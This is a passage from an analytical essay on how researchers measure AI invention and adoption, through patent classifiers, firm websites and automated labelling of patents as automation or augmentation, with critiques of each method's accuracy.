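|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | It contains terms such as "neural network" or "machine learning" | 54,145 | 377% |
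| Scientific citations | It cites at least one research paper in the field of AI | 178,004 | 91% |
| WIPO | It has certain combinations of keywords and patent-office categories | 158,652 | 302% |
| USPTO classifier | A program trained on example patents places it in one of eight AI fields | 595,047 | 107% |

The four methods found about 732,000 different patents between them, but only 10,062 of these, or 1.37 per cent, were found by all four. Hötte and colleagues also compared the methods in pairs, and for every pair, the patents that both methods found made up 20 per cent or less of those that at least one found. This measure of overlap is known as the Jaccard similarity.

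The four methods disagree partly because the keyword method found so few patents. Even if the other three had found all of them, the four methods would have agreed on only 7.4 per cent of the total. A better measure of agreement is the share of keyword patents that all three other methods also found, which was 19 per cent, or 10,062 patents.

The methods detect different things. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, reports that about a third of the US patents granted in 2019 cited any scientific work, so the citation method could not find any AI patents among the rest. The keyword list includes terms for robots. In the published version, 31 per cent of the keyword patents fall in the category that covers industrial operations, compared with 4 per cent of the USPTO's. Some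 of these keyword patents may cover robots that only repeat programmed movements, which Dahlke's definition excludes.

Two studies can apply the same method differently. Hötte and colleagues searched patent titles, abstracts and claims (the legal statements of what an inventor owns) for WIPO's terms. *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023) also used WIPO's categories and terms but searched only titles for key phrases. It found about 132,000 patents for 1976 to 2019, fewer than Hötte and colleagues found in a period 14 years shorter.

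Depending on the method, AI made up between 3 and 17 per cent of the US patents granted in 2019. Keyword patents nearly quintupled over the decade while science patents didn't quite double, so the choice of method could support either the claim that AI invention was taking off or a more sceptical view. Other findings hold for every method. Companies own between 85 and 91 per cent of the patents in each set, and applicants from the United States account for between 62 and 75 per cent. Hötte and colleagues recommend using several methods rather than choosing a best one, which is sensible because it shows which conclusions depend on the method.

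*AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the USPTO classifier has a precision of 40.5 per cent and a recall of 37.5 per cent, despite an accuracy of about 87 per cent. If all three figures describe the same test, about 111 in every 1,000 test patents were AI. The classifier found 42 of these, missed 69 and wrongly flagged 61 others. A program that flagged nothing would have had a higher accuracy, 89 per cent. If the same rates held for all patents, the USPTO's total would still be nearly right, with 100 patents flagged for every 108 real AI patents, but about 60 of those 100 would not be AI.

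Fang and colleagues trained a language model on the USPTO's labelled examples and report a precision of 97.0 per cent and a recall of 91.3 per cent. These figures probably overstate its accuracy. They blame the older classifier's errors on its labelled training data, but they use the same labels to train and test their own, so a high score means that it reproduces those labels well. The test may also have been easy. According to Hötte and colleagues, the USPTO chose its non-AI examples at random from patents with no link to the AI examples, which would leave out many borderline cases.

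Citations provide better evidence that the new classifier is an improvement. Fang and colleagues took the patents that both classifiers called AI and looked at which other patents had citation links to them. Patents that only the new classifier called AI had stronger links to this group than patents that only the USPTO's classifier called AI, so the new classifier does seem to be better. It finds 876,668 AI patents among the roughly 7.7 million that the United States granted between 1976 and 2023, or about 11 per cent.

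### Reading AI adoption from company websites

Patents show who invents AI, but most firms that use it never patent anything. In *Epidemic effects in the diffusion of emerging digital technologies*, Dahlke, Beck and colleagues (2024) instead used text collected in early 2022 from the websites of 1,140,494 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. They chose keywords that appeared often on the websites of known AI adopters, then refined the list using their own expertise and published definitions, including the OECD's. They found 247,846 paragraphs with at least one keyword.

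A company website paragraph that mentions AI might only be a news item, so Dahlke and colleagues labelled 3,000 such paragraphs by hand. They called a paragraph "superficial" if it only gave information about AI, and "deep" if it described the firm's own use of AI, for example in products, services or internal processes, or mentioned staff who work on AI. They then trained a classifier to sort the rest. A neural network converted each paragraph into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a logistic regression assigned a category based on those numbers. They counted a firm as an adopter if its website had at least one deep paragraph.

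By this test, 1.5 per cent of firms had adopted AI. Another 0.7 per cent mentioned AI only superficially, so a keyword search alone would have counted 2.2 per cent of firms as adopters, almost 50 per cent more. The share found by keyword search varied widely by industry, exceeding 11 per cent in information technology services and 4 per cent in finance.

Dahlke and colleagues checked the classifier on 204 randomly chosen companies and found it 91.67 per cent accurate, with 17 mistakes. This accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 204 were adopters. A random sample from all the websites would contain about three, so a program that labelled every firm a non-adopter would be right more than 98 per cent of the time. The check is therefore informative only if the sample came from a narrower group, such as firms that mention AI. The classifier also recognised 97.16 per cent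 of a list of 750 European AI companies. This is good recall for firms that sell AI, which advertise it prominently. Dahlke and colleagues accept that they may miss firms that use AI less visibly, such as in personnel departments.

Their rate is far below the roughly 10 per cent they cite from surveys in several European countries. They attribute the gap to firms rarely mentioning minor uses on their websites. The data also predate ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. Garbers and Gregory (2026), in *The Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence Across Firms*, checked their measure against human-coded examples and found that the share of "AI-active" European firms rose from 1 per cent in 2016 to 12 per cent in 2024, rising markedly faster after 2022.

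### Firms that advertise AI

Websites can also make firms look more advanced than they are. Dahlke and colleagues cite research that describes much of the industry's talk about AI as "hot air", and separate deep from superficial paragraphs partly for this reason. But some of their examples of deep paragraphs are weak evidence of adoption. A maker of household equipment writes that a menu and "artificial intelligence make operation particularly easy and intuitive" on its coffee machine. Another firm promises apprentices work on "various exciting future topics such as robotics or artificial intelligence". The coffee machine might contain a neural network or a few fixed rules, and the apprentices' projects might never start. Since one deep paragraph is enough, either sentence could get its firm counted as an adopter. If prosecutors are right about the shopping app Nate, the marketing that misled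 its investors would also have led a classifier to count it as an adopter.

Exaggeration matters for the study's main finding, which is that AI seems to spread from firm to firm. Firms were more likely to be adopters if many others in their industry or region were, or if their websites had links with firms that displayed deep knowledge of AI. When an industry's share of adopters was 10 percentage points higher than another's, its firms were roughly 2 points more likely to be adopters, a large difference when only 1.5 per cent of all firms are. But firms also copy one another's marketing, and the websites would show the same clusters if firms had copied only the word "AI" and bought nothing.

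Dahlke and colleagues found similar relationships in a survey of almost 1,400 Swiss firms that reported whether they used AI. This makes it less likely that marketing alone explains the results, though managers can exaggerate in surveys too. Dahlke and three of the co-authors worked for ISTARI.AI, which supplied the website data and sells information derived from it, so an independent test of the classifier would be useful.

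Dahlke proposed the sociotechnical definition of AI ten months after this article appeared online, and the article's method fits the definition poorly. The definition requires a system to infer concepts, but a website classifier can only detect that a firm *writes* about AI, and "AI" in an advertisement may refer to almost any software. The definition also requires that the system's purpose be to automate labour or augment intelligence. The labels record where AI appears in the firm, such as in its products or its internal processes, and a process can use AI for either purpose.

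The method comes closest to capturing the part of the test about expectations. Dahlke and colleagues define adopters as firms with an "AI identity", meaning that they present AI to customers, investors and the public as a core part of their products or processes. This gives some evidence of what firms want people to expect of them, but the websites come from a single period, so they can't show how those expectations change. Dahlke's definition would include a firm whose only AI is its spam filter, though that firm would almost certainly fail the test. It might also exclude the coffee machine's maker, which passes.

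### Looking for purposes in the text

Patents are a poor source for identifying an invention's purpose, because inventors have to describe how an invention works but can leave open how people will use it. A patent for software that finds fractures in X-rays might mention both reducing radiologists' workload and helping them notice small breaks. Hospitals could use the software for either, so the inventor has a reason to write a patent that covers both.

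*AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap* (2025) sorted 24,758 AI patents by whether they emphasised automating tasks or involving people. Automation dominated, both overall and in healthcare. The evidence is partly indirect, since it relies on what the tasks are like. For example, patents that reinforce existing ways of working tended to concern predictable tasks that people do alone, which the paper associates with automation. But people can also want help with predictable tasks, such as checking a long invoice for errors.

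This result differs sharply from the American survey, in which about two thirds of firms using AI had used it only to enhance tasks that employees still did. Both could be true, because inventors may aim to replace workers while the firms that buy their products keep the workers and give them new tools. Firms may also never use most of the patented inventions. Diffusion researchers who take purposes from patents are therefore measuring inventors' ambitions, and should compare these with what firms report before drawing conclusions about jobs.

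The obvious test of such labels is whether they agree with those of human readers, but a high agreement figure may come from a different comparison. *Large Language Model Consensus and Corpus-Adaptive Topic Modeling* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Pelaez and colleagues used a language model to label statements about public value in AI patents. These statements are close to what Dahlke means by purpose. On 1,000 sentences, the labels reached 95 per cent agreement with those of another language model, GPT-4. If both models treat every mention of "efficiency" as a public benefit, they will agree on those mentions even where a human reader may object. Having several models vote makes the result depend less on any one of them and shows which documents are disputed, but the models can share the same errors.

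In a proper test, two readers would first independently label the same patents, perhaps 200, as automation, augmentation, both or neither. The researcher would calculate their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, before comparing any program with them. The fracture software example suggests that "both" would be a common label. If the readers often disagreed, better software wouldn't help, because the purpose would be unclear from the text.

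Websites might do somewhat better, since firms use them to tell customers what a product is for. Dahlke and colleagues used a program that groups similar texts on a sample of 100,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI, and found topics such as maintenance, marketing, chatbots and health diagnostics. These are areas of use, and "marketing" could mean that AI writes the advertisements or that it helps a person choose among them. A researcher could send the Census Bureau's question about replaced and enhanced tasks to a few hundred of the firms the classifier labeled adopters. The replies would help show what the firms want AI for and how many of them have any.
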